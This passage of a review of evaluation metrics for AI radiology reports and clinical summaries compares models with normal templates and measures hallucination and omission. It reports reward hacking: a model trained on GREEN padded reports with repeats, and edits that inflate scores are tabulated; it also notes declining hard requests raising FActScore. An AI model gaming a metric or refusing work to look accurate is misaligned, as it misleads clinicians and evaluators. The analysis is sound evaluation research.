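| MAIRA-2 | PadChest | Llama 3 70B | 57.3 | 49.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | IU-Xray | Llama 3 70B | 71.4 | 67.6 |
| Generator with the COLIPRI-CM encoder, positive findings only | CT-RATE | GPT-4o | 26.9 | 19.7 |

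The CT generator's much lower score is not directly comparable with the others, because it comes from a different judge and leaves out normal findings. With normal findings included, its F1 is 67.0.

### A small gain on the same examinations

On MIMIC-CXR, MAIRA-2's precision is 4.6 points higher than MAIRA-1's, and the confidence intervals (51.8–54.2 and 47.3–49.4) do not overlap, so the newer model makes fewer unsupported statements. Its recall is only one point higher, and the intervals overlap, so there is little evidence that it leaves out less.

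Word overlap improved more than entailment did. BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words, rose from 14.2 to 23.1, an increase of more than 60%. MAIRA-2 receives parts of the new report that help it match the radiologist's phrasing. When Bannur and colleagues withheld one of these parts, the comparison section, it was mainly word overlap that fell. In a separate check, GPT-4 counted 2.21 significant errors per report for MAIRA-2 and 2.41 for MAIRA-1, a difference that fits the modest gain in entailment better than the large gain in BLEU.

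### The same model on easier examinations

MAIRA-2's precision is 18.5 points higher on IU-Xray than on MIMIC-CXR, even though its training data included no IU-Xray reports. That difference is four times the gain from one model generation to the next. Bannur and colleagues suggest that IU-Xray may be an easier dataset.

Their CheXbert F1, averaged over its 14 categories, supports this. It is lower on IU-Xray than on MIMIC-CXR (31.9 against 41.6), so MAIRA-2 didn't get better at recognizing abnormalities. IU-Xray has fewer of them. Corbière and colleagues count 0.65 significant findings per reference report there, compared with 2.9 on MIMIC-CXR.

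Suppose a program ignores the image and writes the same four-line normal template for every patient: no effusion, clear lungs, a normal heart, no pneumothorax. For the patient in the example pair, only "no pneumothorax" follows from the reference report, and it is also the only one of the four reference statements that the template covers. Precision and recall are therefore both 1/4. The full draft has the same recall, even though it found an effusion and an enlarged heart.

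For a healthy patient whose reference report contains the same four statements, the template scores 1 on both. If three in ten patients are healthy and the rest are like the one in the example, its average F1 is 0.48. If seven in ten are healthy, the average rises to 0.78, although the program is the same and still doesn't use the image.

Corbière and colleagues measured this effect with RadMatch's count of significant errors. MAIRA-2's reports averaged 2.28 errors on MIMIC-CXR and 0.37 on IU-Xray. Their normal template, which is written without looking at the image, averaged 2.53 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.38 on IU-Xray. Nearly all of MAIRA-2's improvement on IU-Xray therefore comes from the difference in patients, and its score there is statistically indistinguishable from the template's.

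### Edits that raise the score

A single draft's score can also rise without new information. The table shows how several changes to the draft in the example pair affect its score under strict entailment.

| Change to the draft | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Keep only "No pneumothorax" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Replace "small bilateral pleural effusions" with "a pleural effusion" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
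| Repeat the enlarged heart and the absent pneumothorax in other words | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Delete "The bones are intact" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Delete the nodule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Replace the draft with the four-line template | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Deleting the nodule finding is the only edit that clearly helps the patient, assuming there is no nodule, and it raises the score no more than deleting a harmless and probably true sentence about the bones. Deleting almost everything raises the score the most. The vaguer statement about the effusion passes the entailment check, but the doctor no longer learns the effusion's size or side. Repeating a statement raises the score only if the splitter keeps both versions.

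None of these changes raises recall, so recall is harder to inflate by deleting statements, making them vaguer or repeating them. A model can still raise it by adding normal findings that radiologists usually report, which is how the template gets its recall of 0.25.

### Testing models against a normal template

Corbière and colleagues compared 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with a normal template on seven public datasets. They built each template from the normal reports in the training data. For MIMIC-CXR, they copied the most common normal findings section, removed one sentence, and used the resulting text for every patient.

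The table shows some MIMIC-CXR results, in significant errors per report. The first column counts findings that the draft missed or contradicted, and the second counts unsupported or misstated claims in the draft.

| Report | Missed | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CheXOne | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| MAIRA-2 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
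| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.78 | 0.84 | 2.62 |
| Empty report | 2.86 | 0.00 | 2.86 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |

CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2 were the only models to beat the template on this dataset. MedGemma 27B missed fewer findings than the template but added so many unsupported claims that an empty report had fewer errors.

On CT, 38 of the 41 combinations of model and dataset did worse than the template. Only NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT beat it, both on CT-RATE, with 1.67 and 1.91 errors against 2.11. The closest result was on Merlin-CT, a set of abdominal scans. There, nnFoundationViT missed 1.27 fewer significant findings per report than the template (4.07 against 5.34), but it also made 1.31 unsupported claims, which cancelled the gain.

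The template still isn't a good report, since it conveys only 1% of the significant findings on Merlin-CT. A draft that scores worse than the template introduces more errors than it avoids, so a radiologist might have less to correct by starting from the template. Corbière and colleagues note that even if a draft beats the template, showing that it saves time would take a study of radiologists at work.

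The result also depends on counting a false claim as heavily as a missed finding. If a false claim counts half as much, 7 of the 41 CT runs beat the template. If it counts a quarter as much, 13 do, which is still a minority. Someone who mainly wants a draft to draw attention to possible abnormalities could reasonably choose either of these lower weights.

#### Findings stated from habit

Some of the unsupported claims have little to do with the scan. The model Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of all Merlin-CT examinations, and in 86% of those whose reference report describes a prostate. More than nine in ten of its unsupported significant claims were about organs that surgeons had supposedly removed. On AMOS-MM, another set of abdominal scans, it reported a hysterectomy in 76% of the patients whose reference report describes a prostate.

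CT-CHAT shows a similar pattern with common lung findings. It reported emphysema in 65% of the patients whose reference report mentions it and in 58% of the others. For nodules, the figures were 64% and 60%. If a test set contained many patients with nodules, the model would get credit for identifying most of those patients, although it reports nodules almost as often when the radiologist doesn't.

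#### Scores that prefer the template

The template scored higher than every CT model on several older metrics. On CTRG-Chest, a set of chest CT scans, it scored 0.518 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared word sequence, while the best model scored 0.184. The template ranked first on GREEN for three of the four CT datasets. It ranked last on CheXbert F1 for both chest datasets, because a text with no abnormal findings gets no credit for detecting them.

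Corbière and colleagues didn't run RadFact in this comparison. RadFact's CT version for all statements would probably favor the template too, since normal statements dominate that score. The version for positive findings would give the template a recall of zero on any abnormal examination. Reporting both scores would show whether a model's score comes from abnormalities or from routine sentences.

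### Testing models against an empty report

On 150 MIMIC-CXR examinations, Schwartz and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's drafts with a report that contains no findings. The table shows how often the empty report scored higher, with ties counted as half.

| Metric | Empty report wins |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
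| BERTScore | 90.7% |

This test did not include RadFact, but the result follows from RadFact's formula. An empty report entails none of the radiologist's statements, so its recall and F1 are zero. At best, it can tie with a draft that also scores zero.

A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that a metric is good. BLEU almost never prefers the empty report because it has no words to match, so even a draft full of invented findings would beat it. CRIMSON subtracts points for false findings, so a draft can score below zero. If that happens often, some of the drafts may really be worse than an empty report. This would not explain BERTScore's 90.7%, because BERTScore compares numerical representations of words and an empty report has none.

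In RadMatch, Corbière and colleagues found that MAIRA-2 made fewer errors on average than an empty report on MIMIC-CXR. This seems to disagree with CRIMSON, but the CRIMSON figure counts how many individual drafts did worse than an empty report. Schwartz and colleagues also gave MAIRA-2 only the image, while Corbière and colleagues supplied the indication and additional views when available.

### Training a model on its own score

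These weaknesses matter more when a metric becomes a training reward. The model writes drafts, the metric scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring drafts more likely. The model can learn to repeat itself or say less if that raises the score.

Miura and colleagues used their entailment-based score as a reward in 2020, and Delbrouck and colleagues later did the same with RadGraph. Both rewards compare clinical content rather than word overlap, but a model can exploit any reward. CheXalign, a 2025 method, used GREEN scores to choose which drafts a chest X-ray model should prefer. According to Corbière and colleagues, the resulting reports were up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repeated statements.

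Under GREEN's formula, repeating correct findings can raise a report's score. The draft in the example pair scored 3/6, or 0.5. If it repeats the enlarged heart and the absent pneumothorax, and the judge counts the repeats as new matches, the score rises to 5/8, or 0.63.

Corbière and colleagues tested this by adding three kinds of padding to the 200 ReXVal reports. A higher score is better on GREEN but worse on RadMatch.

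| Padding | Change in GREEN | Change in RadMatch errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole report | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Add five general normal statements | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Add three hedged abnormal statements | −0.32 | +2.33 |

Repeating findings improved the GREEN score but barely changed RadMatch's count, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again. Hedged guesses did not improve the results on either metric.

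When the reward is a low error count, a model can improve its score by leaving out every uncertain finding, until it writes little more than a template for a normal scan. On CT, switching to the template would have lowered the count in 38 of the 41 runs. Rewarding correct findings separately would weaken this incentive.

Most of the edits in the table could raise RadFact's F1. RadFact would also be slow to use in training. Bannur and colleagues reported a speed of about 17 seconds per report on a machine with four graphics processors. At that speed, scoring one draft for each of the 158,555 MIMIC-CXR training examples would take about 32 days. More machines would shorten this, but training usually requires several drafts per image.

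A reward can also have little effect. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) includes a model trained with RadCliQ as the reward, which combines several older metrics to estimate the number of errors. With one of the starting models, this training raised F1 over 14 categories only from 0.675 to 0.681. Ordinary training on example reports raised the same F1 to 0.747 and RadGraph F1 from 0.040 to 0.245, but it lowered F1 over a set of three categories from 0.790 to 0.769, so whether it seems to have helped depends on the score used.

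### What a published score should state

Two published scores are comparable only if readers can tell how the researchers produced them. At a minimum, a paper should give:

- The version of the metric and the judge. RadFact has run with Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8-27B. The effect can be large: on the same RadEvalExpert drafts, RadMatch found 2.16 significant errors per report with GPT-6 Astra and 2.63 with GPT-4.1. That gap is about as large as CheXagent-2's lead over the template on MIMIC-CXR.
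- Which statements count, how the software extracts them and how it averages the results. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) gives an example from label scores. One set of generated CT reports had an F1 of 0.485 when a labelling model read the text, but 0.511 when the labels came from the list of abnormalities at the end of each report. The labelling model had also cut off 288 reports that were too long for it.
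- The exact test set. Bannur and colleagues used 3,198 IU-Xray examinations, and Corbière and colleagues used 590.
- What each model received. MAIRA-2 had earlier images and reports in the MIMIC-CXR test by Bannur and colleagues, but not in the one by Corbière and colleagues.
- Any overlap between the training and test data. By word overlap, only the HoloCT models ranked above the template on AMOS-MM, and their training data included 315 of the 399 test scans.
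- Precision and recall separately, with confidence intervals and the variation between runs. Corbière and colleagues estimate that a difference in RadMatch's average must exceed about 0.06 errors per report to stand out from that variation. CheXOne and MAIRA-2 differ by 0.01 on MIMIC-CXR, so their order there means nothing.
- The score of a normal template on the same examinations. It was 0.38 significant errors per report on IU-Xray and 5.34 on Merlin-CT, so a model with one error per report would be poor on the first and remarkable on the second.

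## Hallucination and omission in other medical text

Before RadFact, researchers were already splitting texts into statements and checking each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked language models to write short biographies, split the biographies into *atomic facts* (short sentences with one piece of information each) and had people check every fact against Wikipedia. A model's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%.

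This score measures only precision and excludes biographies a model doesn't write, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult requests. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and InstructGPT almost none, which probably explains part of ChatGPT's lead.

The method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet all three assumptions. Hospital records and clinical notes meet them much less well.

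### Checking a summary against its source

A model that summarizes a patient's record works only from text, so a statement with no support in that text is *unfaithful* to the source by definition, even if it happens to be true. A model that writes a radiology report works from an image. RadFact compares its report with a person's description of that image, so a statement the description doesn't support is only presumed false.

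A summary is faithful if the source notes support it, whether or not it is true. If the model copies a wrong diagnosis from an old note, the summary is still faithful. Adding a penicillin allergy that no note mentions makes it unfaithful, even if the patient really has the allergy.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, check summaries of hospital stays against the patient's record. Their system works in three steps:

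1. A language model splits the summary, and every note in the record, into short statements.
2. For each statement in the summary, a search finds up to 50 of the most relevant statements in the record.
3. Llama 3.1 70B reads these and labels the summary's statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. "Not supported" covers both contradictions and statements that are only partly right.

In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting the patient on a breathing tube. The nurses' notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the system labelled the statement "not supported".

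To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues used two summaries of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, the original by a doctor and one that Llama generated from the notes. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements in the summaries, which took 1,618 hours. A majority vote or further discussion decided the final label. The table shows the best agreement between VeriFact and these final labels.

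| Summary | Unit | Clinicians with each other | VeriFact with the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Written by the model | sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Written by a doctor | single claims | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Written by a doctor | sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the comparison gives VeriFact an advantage, because the final labels combine several people's judgments and so contain fewer individual mistakes. A single clinician would probably also agree with these labels more often than with another clinician.

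High agreement is also easy to reach when almost everything is supported. In one of its best configurations, VeriFact agreed with the final labels on 92.1% of sentences in the model-written summaries without ever labelling one "not addressed". Among statements in model-written summaries that at least one of the three clinicians had labelled "not supported", agreement between the clinicians was only 31% to 34%. So clinicians do dispute whether a record supports a statement, contrary to the first FActScore assumption.

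#### When the author knew more than the record

VeriFact did much worse on the doctors' summaries. The doctors had drawn on conversations with patients and notes from other wards, which the dataset doesn't include. Many of their statements therefore have no support in the available record, although the doctors had good reasons to write them.

Generated radiology reports raise a similar problem, because the image can show findings that the reference report omits. Some of VeriFact's disagreements with the final labels were only between "not supported" and "not addressed". When Chung and colleagues merged these two labels, agreement on individual claims rose from 64.9% to 79.2%, which left disagreement on about one claim in five.

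Records also contradict themselves. One patient's record attributed a confused mental state to an infection, but a nurse had noted that the patient took the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. The summary attributed the confusion to the Ambien. The judge's verdict was "not supported" when the system listed the seven relevant statements by relevance, but "supported" when it listed them by date. The order made little difference across the whole test, but this example shows that it can change the verdict when the source is unclear.

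Long records add another source of error because a search has to find the right passage before the judge can check a claim. A radiology report is short enough for the judge to read in full, but a record may hold dozens of notes. The verdicts of one version of VeriFact matched the final labels on 70.9% of the claims in model-written summaries when it retrieved five statements, and on 88.8% when it retrieved 50. Some apparent hallucinations are therefore true statements whose evidence the search didn't retrieve.

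### Using a reference and a source together

VeriFact does not look for omissions. *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures them by comparing the generated text with a clinician's reference text. Its *claim recall* and *claim precision* are the same fractions as RadFact's later logical recall and logical precision. *DocLens* applies them to three tasks: writing a visit note from a doctor-patient conversation, condensing the findings of a radiology report into an impression, and shortening patients' questions.

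Xie and colleagues say that claim precision measures "conciseness". They assume that the reference contains everything important and nothing else, so a generated claim can lower precision because it is wrong or trivial. If a patient mentions a holiday and the model records it, precision falls even though the statement is accurate.

To separate the two cases, they also require the model to cite the numbered lines of the conversation that support each statement. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that the cited lines entail, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to that support. If a statement cites lines 21, 22 and 23, but line 23 is unrelated, citation recall is 1/1 and citation precision is 2/3.

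The holiday would fail the comparison with the clinician's note but pass the citation check, while an invented symptom would fail both. RadFact offers only the first kind of check, because an X-ray has no lines of text to cite. The table shows what a failure means in each check, assuming the judge is right.

| Check | Compared with | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact | the patient's record | the record gives no full support for the statement, or the search missed it |
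| DocLens citations | the lines the model cited | those lines don't support the statement, though others might |
| DocLens claim precision | a clinician's note on the same visit | the clinician disagreed or left it out |
| RadFact's logical precision | a radiologist's report on the same image | the radiologist disagreed, missed it or left it out |

Xie and colleagues also tested claim recall against medical experts' ratings of how complete the generated notes were. With GPT-4 as the judge, Kendall's tau was 0.65 for the physical examination and 0.64 for the assessment and plan. For ROUGE-L recall, which measures shared word sequences, it was 0.27 and −0.31. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the experts rated only pairs of notes that the two metrics had ranked differently. The experts also didn't rate conciseness, so the study is evidence only for recall, not precision.

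The choice of judge had a large effect here too. In one case the reference made three claims: clear lungs with no wheezes or similar sounds, an unchanged heart murmur, and an abdomen with no masses or tenderness. A generated note left out "unchanged" and didn't mention masses. GPT-4 and the medical experts credited the note with one of the three claims, but the open model Mistral credited it with all three. Mistral treated the absence of tenderness as a possible sign that there were no masses.

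### Omissions that should happen

A radiologist has already selected what to include in a reference report, so we can reasonably expect a generated report to contain most of it. A good visit note, however, leaves out most of what people said, so its recall against the full conversation would be low. To measure harmful omissions, someone has to decide which facts mattered.

In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) use GPT-4 to list the facts in a conversation, find those missing from the summary and list possible diagnoses. Each missing fact then gets an importance weight *i* of 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

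A second weight protects facts that are the only clue to something. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to. A fact in a group of *n* gets a weight of 1/*n*, so one of four signs of inflammation gets 0.25 and a fact with no companions gets 1. The final score adds up the larger weight for each missing fact:

omission score = sum over missing facts of max(i, 1/n)

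If a fact belongs to several groups, the highest 1/*n* counts.

One summary of a visit by a tired, dizzy patient left out five facts. Her low hemoglobin got a weight of 1 and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. Her trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and lack of breathlessness got 0.1 each. The five weights add up to 1.8. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry. The weight of a fact therefore depends on GPT-4 identifying the right diagnoses.

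They compared eight models on 118 conversations. The table shows four of them, with the average weight calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Omitted facts per summary | Omission score | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.72 | 2.41 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.61 | 3.63 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.97 | 3.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.82 | 6.45 | 0.66 |

The average weight is almost the same for every model, so all eight rank in the same order whether or not the omissions are weighted. The weights are more useful for a single summary, where a doctor can use them to decide which missing fact to restore first. The average of 0.65 is surprisingly high, since some of the omitted facts are as minor as a mention of cheeseburgers. Either the models left out important facts, or the second weight gives too many facts a 1 because they have no companion facts.

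Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with 80% of the metric's decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance ratings. They saw the metric's answers to most of the questions before giving their own, which probably raised agreement. Like strict entailment, the metric counts a fact as missing if any part of it is missing, so writing "pain" instead of "severe pain" is an omission.

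### How completely models split clinical notes

All of these methods need a complete list of facts. If the splitter drops a fact from the source or the reference, the method can't detect when the generated text omits it.

*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this step on 2,168 notes from three hospital systems. Four language models split each note into facts, and GPT-4o then checked entailment in both directions. *Fact precision* is the share of facts that the note entails. *Fact recall* is the share of the note's sentences that the list of facts entails, with each sentence weighted by the number of facts it seems to contain. The table gives precision and recall for procedure notes.

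| Splitter | Facts per sentence, procedure notes | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.45 | 1.30 | 98.5 | 92.4 |
| o1-mini | 1.45 | 1.55 | 97.8 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.12 | 0.98 | 95.9 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.60 | 84.2 | 73.7 |

The models rarely invented facts, apart from Llama 3 8B, but they all omitted some. On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 2.6 times as many facts as Llama 3 8B from the same text. The denominator of a per-statement hallucination rate would therefore depend heavily on which model split the text. The models varied less on procedure notes, which are shorter, so the choice of model probably matters less for a chest X-ray report than for a discharge summary.

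Even with a recall of 92%, nearly every list can be incomplete. When medical experts reviewed 20 lists of facts, only one included everything in the note. Some lists for long notes had more than 200 facts and were still incomplete. Without the weighting, GPT-4o's recall on procedure notes falls from 92.4% to 78.7%. All four splitters date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may omit less.

GPT-4o judged entailment fairly well but accepted somewhat too many pairs. On 1,036 pairs that experts had also labelled, it found 96% of the true entailments, but 14% of the pairs it accepted were not entailments.

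### Measured rates in notes and summaries

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 visit notes sentence by sentence against the transcripts. The notes came from 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly using GPT-4 with different prompts. A note sentence without evidence in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and a clinically relevant transcript sentence missing from the note counted as an omission. Either kind of error was *major* if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

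| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Share rated major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows follow from the published counts. A note contains about nine omissions for every hallucination, even though the omission rate is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate. The omission rate is low because its denominator includes every sentence of the conversation, relevant or not. If only a quarter of those sentences belonged in a note, the rate would be about 14% instead of 3.45%.

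Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumber major hallucinations by more than three to one. In a pilot of AI-written discharge summaries, the researchers also called high omission rates the biggest remaining hurdle, according to TechTarget.

The overall rates also combine prompts with very different results. Over the same number of consultations, one prompt led to 1 major hallucination and another to 25. Major omissions ranged from 0 to 61. The worst prompt for hallucinations had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note, so extracting facts may not help with writing a text even though it helps with checking one. Asgari and colleagues improved their prompts on a small set of practice consultations and reported results on the same kind of data, so the best prompts may do less well on real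 consultations. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which had used some of the prompts in its own product.

#### From sentences to whole documents

The average note in this study has 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are spread at random, about 35% of notes contain at least one. If the errors cluster in a few notes, the share is lower.

The same writing looks much worse when the measure is the share of documents that contain any error. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, checked summaries of 100 emergency visits for inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were free of errors, but the errors' potential for harm averaged only 0.57 on a scale up to 7. MDedge reported that in a 2024 study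 by the company Mendel, almost every summary of a medical record by GPT-4o or Llama 3 contained a hallucination.

A low hallucination rate per sentence also makes automatic checking difficult. Suppose 15 out of 1,000 sentences contain a hallucination, and a judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the correct sentences. It will flag 12 hallucinations and about 49 correct sentences, so four out of five warnings will be false alarms. A doctor who keeps finding false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

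#### What counts as a hallucination

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences between models explain only part of this range, because authors also define hallucination differently.

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery. In 45% of the hallucinations, a model named the wrong side of the body, and in another 31% it named the wrong vessel as reopened. Both would be location errors under GREEN's categories for radiology.

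In *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology*, Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) also count missed findings and wrong measurements, such as 3.2 cm for a 4.1 cm lesion, as hallucinations. They quote rates of 8% to 15% and acknowledge that the range reflects different counting methods. In *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination" only for realistic but false abnormalities in AI-generated images, and call the removal of a real lesion an "illusion".

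Suppose the source describes fluid on the left side of the chest and the generated text puts it on the right. The table applies five definitions to this mistake, extending the one for images to text.

| Definition | How the mistake counts |
|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | a hallucination in the note, and possibly also an omission from the transcript |
| Salehi and colleagues | a hallucination, because it misplaces a finding |
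| Xia and colleagues | a hallucination on the right and an illusion on the left |
| GREEN | a wrong location |
| Lim and colleagues, in the Seoul study | not a hallucination, because an X-ray can show which side the fluid is on |
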